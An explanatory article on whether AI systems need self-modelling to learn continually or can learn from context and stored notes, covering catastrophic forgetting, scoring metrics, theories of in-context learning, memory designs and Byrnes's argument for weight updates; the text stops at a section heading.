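# Whether AI systems need self-modelling to learn continually, or can learn from context alone

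## What continual learning, in-context learning and self-modelling mean

Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills from a changing stream of experience without losing old ones. People do this all their lives, but artificial neural networks, which underlie most of today's AI, have been bad at it since researchers first tried to teach them one thing after another in the 1980s. Researchers disagree about whether a machine needs some model of itself to do better, or only a good way of storing what it has encountered. A fair part of the disagreement comes from people using the same terms for different things.

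Suppose an AI assistant works in the same office for a year. It is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. In January it files an invoice under the wrong client, because two clients have almost the same name, and somebody corrects it. It also has no information about which figures the finance director wants in thousands, or that the expenses tool rejects American dates. By December a human assistant would have learned all this, and would also have become better at the job in ways nobody could list. What must change inside the AI assistant for it to do the job better in December than in January?

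A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. By default, developers train a language model and then freeze its weights before release, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Such a model learns nothing from its conversations with users, and every interaction starts fresh, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Given an empty input, the model is the same on 1 December as it was on 1 January. Its developer may have replaced it with a newer model in that time, but that change comes from the developer's work rather than the model's own learning.

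### Where a year's experience can go

The change can live in the weights, in the context window or in external memory.

To put the correction in the weights, someone trains the model on January's corrections, so that it gets the client right without a reminder. The context window is the text the model can read at once. As long as the correction is still in that text, the model can use it. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task by reading examples or feedback in the input, with the weights unchanged. External memory means notes, files or a database that the system writes and later reads back into its context window. The assistant might save a line explaining that the two clients are separate companies. That line affects the model's output only when it is read back into the context window, so external memory relies on in-context learning.

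*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares these stores. Text in the context window takes effect at once, but it is lost when the session ends, and performance can fall as the text grows, even within the supported length. External memory lasts between sessions, and people can edit it directly. As it fills up, though, an old note can rank so low in the search results that the model never sees it, which the paper calls "functional forgetting". Knowledge in the weights needs no retrieval and may carry over to cases unlike the one it was learned from, but writing it takes more computation, and individual facts are hard to find and remove. The paper also counts a fourth store, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads and that a system can save for reuse. Because these numbers represent text the model has read, they can be grouped with the context window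 for most purposes.

Most systems in use rely on notes and context. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, observe that most work on adapting language-model agents extends the context window or builds a memory around a frozen model. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, find that the field now treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context.

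### Continual learning, forgetting and plasticity

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream of data. "Non-stationary" means that the incoming data changes over time, as when an office moves to new software or a client leaves. "Incremental" means that new learning adds to earlier learning instead of overwriting it.

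The definition does not specify where the learning is stored. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) applies it to a language model whose weights stay fixed. At each stage, an update procedure uses a new batch of examples to revise the existing text (prompts, written skills and other notes). The aim is for the revised text to guide the model to do well on both the new task and the earlier ones. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, would not accept this as "real" continual learning, a label he reserves for learning that changes the weights. The wider definition is a better starting point, because the narrow one rules out learning from context alone by definition.

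Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when training on new data overwrites the weights it relied on. Suppose the office trains its assistant in June on several thousand expense claims. Training moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the error on expense claims. Many of those weights also carried what the model had learned about invoices, and nothing in the procedure protects it. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found drastic forgetting in simple networks after even a little training on new material. Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the harm might be mild, because many small adjustments might mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks if the trainer mixes invoices and expense claims together, so the forgetting comes from learning them one after the other rather than from a lack of capacity.

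Plasticity, a network's ability to learn new things, can fail separately from its memory of old ones. Dohare and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long series of equally difficult two-way sorting tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They scored each network only on the task it had just studied, so forgetting could not affect the result. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they had declined badly, commonly to near or below the level of a simple linear network. By December, an assistant with this problem might still handle the work it learned in January but be unable to learn anything new.

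Protecting old skills often makes new ones harder to learn, a trade-off called the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds the same trade-off in agents that keep their weights fixed and adapt through retrieved notes and stored skills. For example, such an agent can let a poor new note displace a good older one.

### Scoring a continual learner

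The standard scores come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Teach a system T tasks in order, and after each one test it on all T. Write R(i,j) for its accuracy on task j once it has finished learning task i. Average accuracy is the mean score over all tasks at the very end:

ACC = (1/T) × sum over i from 1 to T of R(T,i)

Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks after later ones have come along:

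BWT = (1/(T−1)) × sum over i from 1 to T−1 of (R(T,i) − R(i,i))

Here are some invented numbers for the office.

| Tested | Invoices | Scheduling | Expense claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning invoices | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After learning scheduling | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| After learning expense claims | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row: (0.60 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80. Backward transfer is the average change in each earlier task's score since the assistant first learned it: ((0.60 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.80)) / 2 = −0.10. Negative values mean forgetting, so on average the assistant lost ten points on its earlier tasks. That average combines a thirty-point loss on invoices with a ten-point gain on scheduling from the later training, so the whole table is needed to see how performance on each task changed.

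A system that learns nothing also has a backward transfer of zero, so that score alone doesn't show success. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested several methods on twenty tasks that involved recognising handwritten digits, rotated to a different angle in each task. Using a separate small network for each task gave a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 0.56. Their own method, which stores some examples from earlier tasks and constrains weight changes that would raise the error on them, reached an accuracy of 0.86 and a backward transfer of +0.05. A single ordinary network with no protection against forgetting had an accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. Training it on each task's data five times instead of once made it forget more, with accuracy falling to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40.

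The same table works whether a system stores what it learns in notes or in weights. It assumes that the work can be divided into tasks, but office work rarely comes in labelled blocks. Van de Ven and colleagues call settings task-free when one kind of work gradually changes into another. In those settings, the tester has to pick a fixed set of jobs and repeat them through the year.

The assistant may also do better in December for reasons unrelated to learning, such as easier work or a longer context window. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends a matched comparison, which here means running the same December tasks once with the accumulated state and once with that state wiped, while keeping the model, tools and computing budget equal. The difference between the two scores is what the stored experience contributed. If the assistant does no better with its accumulated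 state than without it, it has not learned anything useful for those tasks, even if it has stored many notes.

### Four things people call self-modelling

Nothing so far requires the assistant to represent itself. A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own states or processes, which it uses for prediction or control. Writers on learning use the term for at least four things.

The most limited form of self-modelling is a system's estimate of its own uncertainty. For example, an assistant might assign an invoice to a client, estimate a 60% chance that it is right, and send the invoice to a person for checking because the estimate is below 80%. Dorovatas and colleagues mention systems that use an uncertainty signal to decide when to search their long-term memory. This kind of estimate describes the system's answer but very little else about the system.

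An attention schema is a simplified self-model of what the system is attending to and how its attention will change. Attention here means the process by which signals compete for limited processing resources. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls this competition better because it has a rough model of it, much as it has a rough model of the body. The body model lets you report with your eyes shut that your arm is in the air, but not what its muscles and blood vessels are doing, and they propose that the model of attention leaves out similar detail.

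Language models also have a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much each piece of the input counts in processing the next piece. A model can have this mechanism without having a schema of it. For example, the assistant can give heavy weight to a client's name without representing the fact that it does so. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a schema had to be added to networks that already had this kind of attention. The paper reports gains in judging other agents' attention and in cooperating with them, which are different tasks from remembering January's invoices in December.

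A system can also model its own learning process. The assistant's model might record that it learns a new form better from ten worked examples than from the manual, or that its scheduling stopped improving in August. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) divides this ability into assessing one's own capabilities and strategies, deciding what and how to learn, and reflecting on how the learning went. In the self-improving agents the paper examines, fixed loops designed by people did most of this.

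Finally, some writers mean consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see the invoice. Graziano (2024) argues in *Illusionism Big and Small* that people believe and say they have conscious experience because the attention schema leaves out all the machinery of attention and depicts it as an intangible mental grasp of things. Someone who rejects his theory has no reason to infer consciousness from an attention schema.

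Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A weather program can give well-judged probabilities without a model of attention. An attention schema need not record which lessons worked. A short script that watches the error rate and picks the next batch of training examples keeps track of learning, yet hardly anyone would think it has an inner life. "Self-monitoring" is the safer word for tracking confidence, errors or learning progress, since it doesn't imply anything about attention or experience.

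### What "needed" can mean

"Needed" is as ambiguous as "self-model". In its strongest sense, it means that learning without a self-model is impossible, whatever resources are available. Establishing that claim takes a proof, and one working counterexample refutes it. A weaker claim is that learning without a self-model is possible but impractical, because it would take too much computing, data or time. The evidence here is how much of these resources learning requires and how fast that amount grows, and a more efficient method can refute the claim. The weakest claim is that a self-model merely helps. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing or disabling one component and seeing which abilities suffer. If the scores drop, that system was using the component, though another design might do without it.

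People easily switch between these senses of "need". *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) takes from Graziano's theory the prediction that attention is possible without a schema but harder to control. This means a schema helps with attention, which is far from claiming that continual learning is impossible without one. Liu and van der Schaar use "require" in their title, but they object that human-designed loops limit scalability and adaptability, which sounds more like a claim of impracticality. Byrnes grants that a language model could, in a trivial sense, do anything through its context window by emulating a general-purpose computer, but he objects that this is unrealistic.

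*What LLMs lack*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, claims that learning needs consciousness. It lists memory and learning while solving a problem among the abilities that require consciousness in humans. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues the reverse, that consciousness needs continual learning. Suppose the office assistant really does learn all year. The essay's claim would imply that the assistant is conscious, but under Hoel's it may not be, because learning may be only one of several conditions for consciousness.

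Three main positions remain. On the self-model view, a system needs a consciousness-like model of itself, such as a model of its own attention, to learn continually. On the weights view, it needs changes to its weights but no self-model. On the context view, a model with fixed weights can learn continually from its context window and stored notes.

Those who favour notes and context differ in how much they claim. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that balancing old and new learning does not strictly require continuous weight updates, whereas *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, predicts only that notes and long contexts will become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027. Dorovatas and colleagues want both, with notes for fast adaptation and occasional training to move what has accumulated into the weights. Someone could also consistently believe that learning from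 context alone is possible but that updating the weights takes fewer resources.

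## How a model learns from its context with fixed weights

The context view rests on in-context learning, a term Brown and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented the language model GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 as many worked examples of a task as its context window would hold, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, it scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. They described training as an outer loop that changes the weights over a vast amount of text, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs each time the model reads an input, without changing the weights.

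### From examples to an answer

Suppose the office assistant's input reads "Northgate Ltd goes to account 12. Northgate Holdings goes to account 31. Northgate Holdings goes to account". The model has to supply what comes next.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, it uses weights fixed during training to compute three more vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Attention multiplies the current token's query by the keys of the tokens before it, and a larger product means a closer match. A function called softmax turns these products into shares that add up to one. The layer then mixes the values in those proportions, so the line about Northgate Holdings can contribute much more than the line about Northgate Ltd. A small feedforward network processes the result, and the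 next layer repeats these steps on the new vectors. The final layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token, and "31" should now be more probable than "12".

The model's weights don't change. Swapping the two account numbers in the examples should swap the answer too, and deleting the examples removes their effect. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why this computation should amount to learning.

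### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that attention can do the same arithmetic on the examples in its input.

Take the rule y = 2x. The model reads two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and must predict y for x = 3. Ordinary training would fit a slope w, starting from 0, by repeating this step:

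new w = w + (step size / N) × sum over examples of (y − w·x) × x

N is the number of examples, and the bracket is the remaining error on each one. With a step size of 0.2 and two examples, the multiplier is 0.1. At the start the errors are 2 and 4, so the slope rises by 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0. The errors are now 1 and 2, so the next step adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5, which makes the slope 1.5. The prediction for x = 3 goes from 0 to 3 to 4.5, and further steps bring it closer to 6.

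Attention can reach the same predictions without storing a slope. The new input, 3, acts as the query, each example's x as its key, and its remaining error as its value. The first layer multiplies the query by each key, weights the errors by these products, and gets 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3. It also subtracts the part of each error it has accounted for, so (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (2, 4) becomes (2, 2). The second layer does the same with the remaining errors and gets 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5. The total is 4.5, as before, and the weights stay fixed throughout.

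The proof covers linear attention, which uses the raw query-key products without a softmax. One such layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent, and a stack of K layers can reproduce K steps. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training won't necessarily find the weights that do this. To test whether it does, Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear layers on randomly generated regression problems. The trained layers performed the same as one step of gradient descent, and their weights matched the construction in the proof, apart from differences in scale.

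On this account, depth limits how many steps a model can take in one pass. In the slope example, the error halves with each layer, so the prediction is 5.25 after three layers and about 5.99 after ten. Adding examples bases each step on more data but doesn't add steps, because a layer processes all the examples at once. A better step size can reduce the number of steps needed. With a step size of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the slope in this example goes from 0 to 2 in one step, and von Oswald and colleagues found that training can learn a good step size. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn a second-order method instead. Such a method also uses the curvature of the error, meaning how fast the gradient changes, and generally needs fewer steps.

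A model can also take more steps by running the same layers repeatedly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a looped model predicted unfamiliar artificial languages better than an ordinary 12-layer one. The looped model was also twice as wide, which may explain part of the improvement. On school mathematics problems, the looped model still did better with fewer parameters, but the ordinary model almost caught up when both were given eight worked examples.

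In-context learning can exactly match gradient descent in toy models that do linear regression using attention without softmax. Nobody has shown that a full-size language model learns from its context this way, and von Oswald and colleagues expect gradient descent to explain only "a limited part" of in-context learning.

### Context as a temporary weight change

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) start from the output instead. They ask what change to the weights would produce the same output without the context.

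Write A(x) for the output of attention when the model reads only the query x, and A(C, x) for its output when the model also reads a context C. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feedforward network that comes next. The edit is:

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Suppose attention outputs 4 without the context and 6 with it, using single numbers in place of vectors, and W is 0.5. With the context, the next layer receives 0.5 × 6 = 3. The formula gives ΔW = 0.5 × 2 × 4 / 16 = 0.25, so without the context the edited weight also gives 0.75 × 4 = 3. In a real model, ΔW is a matrix of rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. This matrix is the smallest edit that passes the same numbers on to the rest of the network.

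The theorem makes few assumptions. It requires A(x) to be nonzero, and the formula above applies to a single block without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Dherin and colleagues extend the theorem to stacks of blocks with skip connections, where the edit also changes a vector. Unlike the gradient-descent proof, the theorem covers softmax attention and networks without attention.

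But the equality also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't explain why the change in output is useful. The computer never carries out the edit, and the edit depends on the query, so every new token would need a different one. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the sequence of edits as gradient descent, but they note that any sequence of additive changes can be rewritten this way. They recover a real gradient step on the prediction error only with linear attention and weights they chose by hand.

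The experiments all used linear regression. In a 10-layer transformer, the edited network without context matched the original with context to about one part in a million, and the implicit edits lowered the error much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Another experiment tested a single permanent edit, fitted on up to 100 sample queries, in place of the changing ones. In a one-layer model, this edit nearly reproduced the context's effect on queries outside the sample. If that worked in large models, an office could turn a long set of instructions into a lasting weight change, and learning from context would differ less from learning by changing weights than it seems to.

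### Working out which task it is

A different explanation treats the examples as evidence about which task the model is facing. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) writes the prediction as:

p(y | x, examples) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | examples) dθ

Here θ stands for a possible task. The model makes a prediction for each possible task and weights it by how probable that task is given the examples. Suppose that, after training, the model gives equal probability to two rules, "double it" and "add one". The example (1, 2) fits both, so for x = 3 the model gives 6 and 4 equal probability. The example (2, 4) fits only doubling, so the prediction becomes 6 at once, without passing through intermediate values such as 4.5.

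A learner of this kind can only choose among or combine rules to which it already gives some probability. The office assistant could easily pick up a new client's filing rule, because that rule resembles thousands in its training text, but it would find it harder to learn a skill unlike anything in training.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces in-context learning to training on documents that stay on one subject, so that predicting the next word requires inferring what the document is about. In tests on a small artificial dataset, both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, learned in context. They also showed behaviours seen in large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* objects that a Bayesian predictor and some other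 mechanism could both get the best possible score, so a good score doesn't show which one a network uses. It also reports machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár's criticism that the 2021 analysis makes very strong assumptions about how the test resembles the training data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the earlier Bayesian work as confined to toy domains and proposes a version for large models.

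### Several tasks in one context

Everything above concerns one task at a time, but continual learning requires learning a sequence of tasks. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that a model can retain a task learned in context while it works on others.

The tasks were random Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the present one, according to a table of probabilities. For example, A might usually be followed by C but sometimes by B. Because the tables were random, they had no meaning that a model could have learned in training. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus similarly used nonsense syllables to study human memory. The simple chains had four symbols and the complex ones eight. A score of 1 means the model's predictions match the table, and 0 means they are no better than treating every symbol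 as equally likely.

Kang and colleagues compared three practice schedules. In single practice, the model read one block of 100 symbols from the target task. In massed practice, it read 500 in a row. In distributed practice, it read the same 500 in five blocks, each followed by 10 to 600 symbols from other tasks. A label marked which task each stretch belonged to. The model then read up to about 700 symbols from a distracting task before it was tested on the target task.

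After single or massed practice, the language models' scores dropped sharply as soon as the task changed. Distributed practice largely prevented this, and it worked best with gaps of 100 to 400 symbols. People also remember better when they space out their practice, up to a point. For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained a small network on the same sequences in three ways: with no protection against forgetting, with replay of stored examples, and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier. These are some of the scores after distributed practice.

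| System | 4 symbols, no delay | 4 symbols, after 600 | 8 symbols, no delay | 8 symbols, after 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mamba | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Small network, no protection | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Small network, replay | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Small network, EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

LLaMA3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, clearly scores highest, but the networks with replay and EWC also forgot very little. They scored lower mainly because they had learned less to begin with, which isn't surprising, since they are tiny and were trained from scratch, while LLaMA3-8B had already been trained on a large amount of text. Only the network without replay or EWC shows the forgetting that in-context learning is supposed to avoid.

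The sequences were also short, at around 2,000 symbols. Everything the model had to remember was still in its context window, so the experiment tested whether it could find and use old text among newer text. A year of office work wouldn't fit in that window. It is also unclear which models were tested, because the references for "DeepSeek-R1" and "RWKV-7" lead to DeepSeek Coder 7B and RWKV-4.

The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the claim. Kang and colleagues fitted a standard model of human memory to each system's scores and measured how far the fitted values were from human ones. Mamba, which uses a compressed running state instead of ordinary attention, came closest, but its value for memory noise was still almost 16 standard deviations from the human average. LLaMA3-8B, which retained the most, was the least human-like of the seven systems, including the three small networks.

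*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports that in-context learning works better when related examples come together in blocks. This may be compatible with the benefit of spacing, despite the apparent conflict, because even in distributed practice Kang's models processed 100 symbols of the target task in a row, and the test came after a delay.

By contrast, *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) shows that a linear attention layer blends tasks it reads in a row. Suppose the layer reads many examples of y = 2x and then equally many of y = 4x. With enough of both, it predicts with a slope near 3, the average, although the current rule has a slope of 4. More examples of both reduce the noise but don't remove this error.

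Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small but real language model. It was given examples of judging whether a review was positive, then examples of sorting news by topic, and then another review to judge. With one example of each task, its accuracy on reviews fell from 0.934 to 0.472. With 19 of each, it fell from 0.922 to 0.536. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

A model with fixed weights can still forget. Unlike catastrophic forgetting in the weights, this forgetting comes from how attention combines old examples with new ones. It is easier to repair because the old examples are still in the context window. In Kang's experiments, adding task labels improved retention for every model and schedule, with the largest gains under distributed practice.

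### Carrying the context across sessions

When the session ends, the window empties. Momeni, Mazumder and colleagues, in *In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner*, point out that a model can't simply keep every example in its input, because each new task makes the input longer until it exceeds the limit. External memory deals with this by loading only what the current job seems to need. (Hoel counts the context window itself as a kind of external memory.)

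*Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual memory design. The system saves each note with a vector representing its meaning. When a request arrives, the system computes a vector for it, finds the few notes with the closest vectors, and copies them into the context window, where the model uses them through in-context learning. The search doesn't account for when a note was saved, so if Northgate Holdings moved from account 31 to account 44 in September, a January note listing account 31 may match the request just as well as the newer one. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) adds that stale and low-quality entries build up over long use and crowd the search results, so a memory needs a way to discard entries as well as save and find them.

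Another approach is to keep a single document of advice and revise it after each job. Asking the model to rewrite the whole document every time can fail, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Agentic Context Engineering*. In one run on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating everyday apps, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model was getting 66.7% of the tasks right. At the next rewrite, the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no document.

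Their own method, ACE, replaces the rewrite with small edits. The document is a list of separate items, each with an identifier and two counters for how often it has helped or harmed. In the office, it would run as follows:

1. The Generator, a language model with the current list in its context, tries to file the Northgate Holdings invoice. It marks the items that were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, such as an error message from the accounts system. It works out what went wrong, in up to five rounds: the assistant matched only the first word of the client's name.
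3. The Curator turns this into a short new item, such as "Check the full company name before choosing an account."
4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, adds the item to the list and updates the counters on existing items. It then removes near-duplicates, either after every edit or only when the list outgrows the context window.
5. The Generator reads the revised list on the next invoice.

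Zhang and colleagues used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three parts in their tests, so a stronger model wasn't guiding a weaker one. They report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones over other methods that change the input, so the results don't show how ACE compares with training the weights. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that can revise both the document and the procedure for writing it. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts at the tasks.

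### Whether any of this involves a self-model

None of these accounts includes an explicit self-model. In the slope example, the layers track the remaining error on each example, which is information about the data. The Bayesian account assigns probabilities to possible tasks, and the implicit-update formula compares two outputs of the same layer. A standard external memory compares vectors. ACE comes closest, since its counters record which advice has worked, but this is simple self-monitoring in a loop that people designed.

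Dorovatas and colleagues regard learned control over one's own learning as essential for a fully autonomous continual learner, but treat it as a separate research problem from memory. A large language model might also contain some representation of its own processing that these theories leave out. But von Oswald's single layer has no room for such a representation, and it still learns a rule from examples it has never encountered. So not all learning from context requires a self-model, although fitting a slope is much simpler than learning an office job over a year.

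## How far learning in context can replace changing the weights

A model with fixed weights can learn a filing rule from a few examples, but an office job involves much more. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that a frozen language model can't match what people learn over years, however much text it can read. He doesn't argue that language models are stupid or that they can never lead to superintelligence.

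### Byrnes's argument for changing the weights

Byrnes starts with two systems that clearly learn. AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, and the earlier deep Q network learned Atari games by trial and error. Each has a way of choosing its next move and a rule for permanently changing its weights to improve later moves. Both can go from random weights to expert play without an expert to copy, and what they learn later builds on what they learned earlier. Byrnes thinks the human brain works in broadly the same way, though he presents this as his own claim.

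Byrnes separates information, which is a record of what is going on, from knowledge, which gives someone new ways to understand the world and act in it. An accountant uses information when she looks up that Northgate Holdings has moved to account 44, and knowledge when she glances at a client's books and senses that the client is running out of cash. Byrnes complains that people who propose longer context windows or better notes are trying to prevent the loss of information, when building knowledge is the harder problem. He writes that no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what she would gain from twenty years of work in a field, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

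Byrnes's main argument is about imitation. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so it might also pick up their way of learning. To test this idea, he imagines a transformer trained to predict each move of a deep Q network as the network learns the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million steps of improvement. He then asks whether the transformer, playing by itself with its weights frozen, would improve as the deep Q network did.

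Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program, would be able to imitate a deep Q network as it learns, because it would find the network's own program, including the rule that changes its weights. But nobody can build a computer that could run it. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set of programs, those a transformer can run in a forward pass (one run of the input through the layers), and more data only helps find the closest match among them. Byrnes thinks the match will be poor, because a transformer with frozen weights would have to use its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading, to mimic another network's weights as they change over millions of steps. He concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run those steps and change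 real weights.

A frozen transformer is limited in what it can compute, but Byrnes doesn't prove that this limit rules out large-scale learning. He argues that running even one large learning algorithm takes so much compute that a model can't find the right one by running many side by side. He notes that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms choose among alternatives that about 100 bits could specify, far less than the information in such an algorithm's source code. He also asserts that nothing changes if the model makes 10,000 forward passes and writes out its reasoning along the way. He doesn't support this claim enough, since written text lets a frozen model store results outside its activations and build on them later.

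Byrnes applies the argument to language models with two thought experiments, both of which rely on his opinion. In the first, a model's context window holds a very long textbook on a science unlike anything in its training data. On whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, Byrnes writes "absolutely not". In the second, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years. Byrnes thinks real geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but language models with frozen weights would not, because a model that can't build on one unfamiliar field can't invent a succession of them. He allows that future language models might keep up if the datacentre were sealed for only a minute, since von Oswald and colleagues showed that context can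 imitate a few weight updates.

### Databases, longer contexts and newer models

One reader asked Byrnes about a system that records what a user mentions, such as a favourite colour, in a database the model can consult later. Byrnes answered that this isn't "real" continual learning, though people can call it whatever they want. The reader objected that such a database could hold the contents of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet. *Continual Learning in Transition* supports the reader's use of the term. It counts a system as learning during use if what the system finds out persists and affects its later behaviour, whether it is stored in notes or in the weights. But the textbooks would help only if the model could understand them, so the disagreement is still about whether a model can understand a textbook it has never seen.

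Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that a transformer trained on the recorded learning histories of other agents could improve at new tasks by trial and error, with its weights frozen. They called the method algorithm distillation. Byrnes mentions the result but hesitates to take it at face value. Even if it holds, it covers only simple tasks from the same families as the training tasks. It is evidence against the blanket claim that models can't learn to learn by imitation, but it doesn't show much about learning over a twenty-year career.

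Today's language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of imitation. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes replied that his claim about imitation held regardless of one's view of later training. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach a model to learn from its notes in ways that no human text demonstrates. The limit on what a frozen transformer can compute would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how the weights were trained.

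Amodei has suggested that long contexts may be enough for many purposes. The podcast interviewer Patel asked him in February 2026 whether continual learning was necessary, giving the example of a video editor who after six months understands the job in a way current models would struggle to match. Amodei answered that broad training and a context of a million tokens might already be sufficient, and that models given that much context are "very good at learning and adapting". He thinks making contexts longer is a matter of engineering and of running the models, and needs no research breakthrough.

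The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave Patel a similar answer in 2025. He expects more context, computing power and tools to make models behave as if they were learning continuously, without any change to the weights. One of his readers compared such a model to an amnesiac who lives by a very long diary. Written notes work well for client accounts and date formats, but relying on them is a serious problem for skills that people can't put into words, including the improvements in a good assistant that nobody could list.

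*Prosaic Continual Learning* relies on notes for information about a particular workplace and on the developer's next model for greater intelligence. At the end of each task, the current model writes short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. The model that replaces it inherits both and compresses them.

The essay illustrates the storage limit with invented numbers. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and one task needs 500,000 of them, leaving 500,000 for memories. If the model does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the space lasts 500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. A successor with a larger window or better compression would extend this time further.

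The proposal doesn't require the notes to enter the successor's weights, but a reader suggested publishing them so that the next model would learn them in training. The essay concedes that if the gap between models shrank from 50 days to an hour, the process would be functionally the same as continual learning. This defence of learning from context therefore still relies on someone changing the weights, though less often and away from the workplace.

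The essay also links note-writing to self-monitoring. To write a useful memory, a model has to distinguish what it learned in context from what was already in its weights, since a fresh copy will have only the latter. It also has to guess how a future copy will read the note. The essay attributes the poor quality of early memory features mainly to this difficulty. If that is right, learning from notes benefits from a limited kind of self-model.

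The essay proposes training this skill directly. A model would write memories after a task, a fresh copy would use them on other tasks, and the reward would depend on how well both did, with a penalty for long memories. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the first, but about 10% would be quite different, so that models also learn when to ignore a memory. The essay calls this a sketch and reports no tests of it.

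Two other essays give reasons to doubt that periodic upgrades or notes would be enough. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that repeatedly training a model on new data improves its general understanding of the world but doesn't give it a memory of what has been happening. People compress their experience into general understanding and can still recall particular events in order. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that changing the weights could form new abstractions. Such abstractions are close to what Byrnes means by knowledge, and only experiments can show how much a given job depends on them.

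### Eight ways to update the same model

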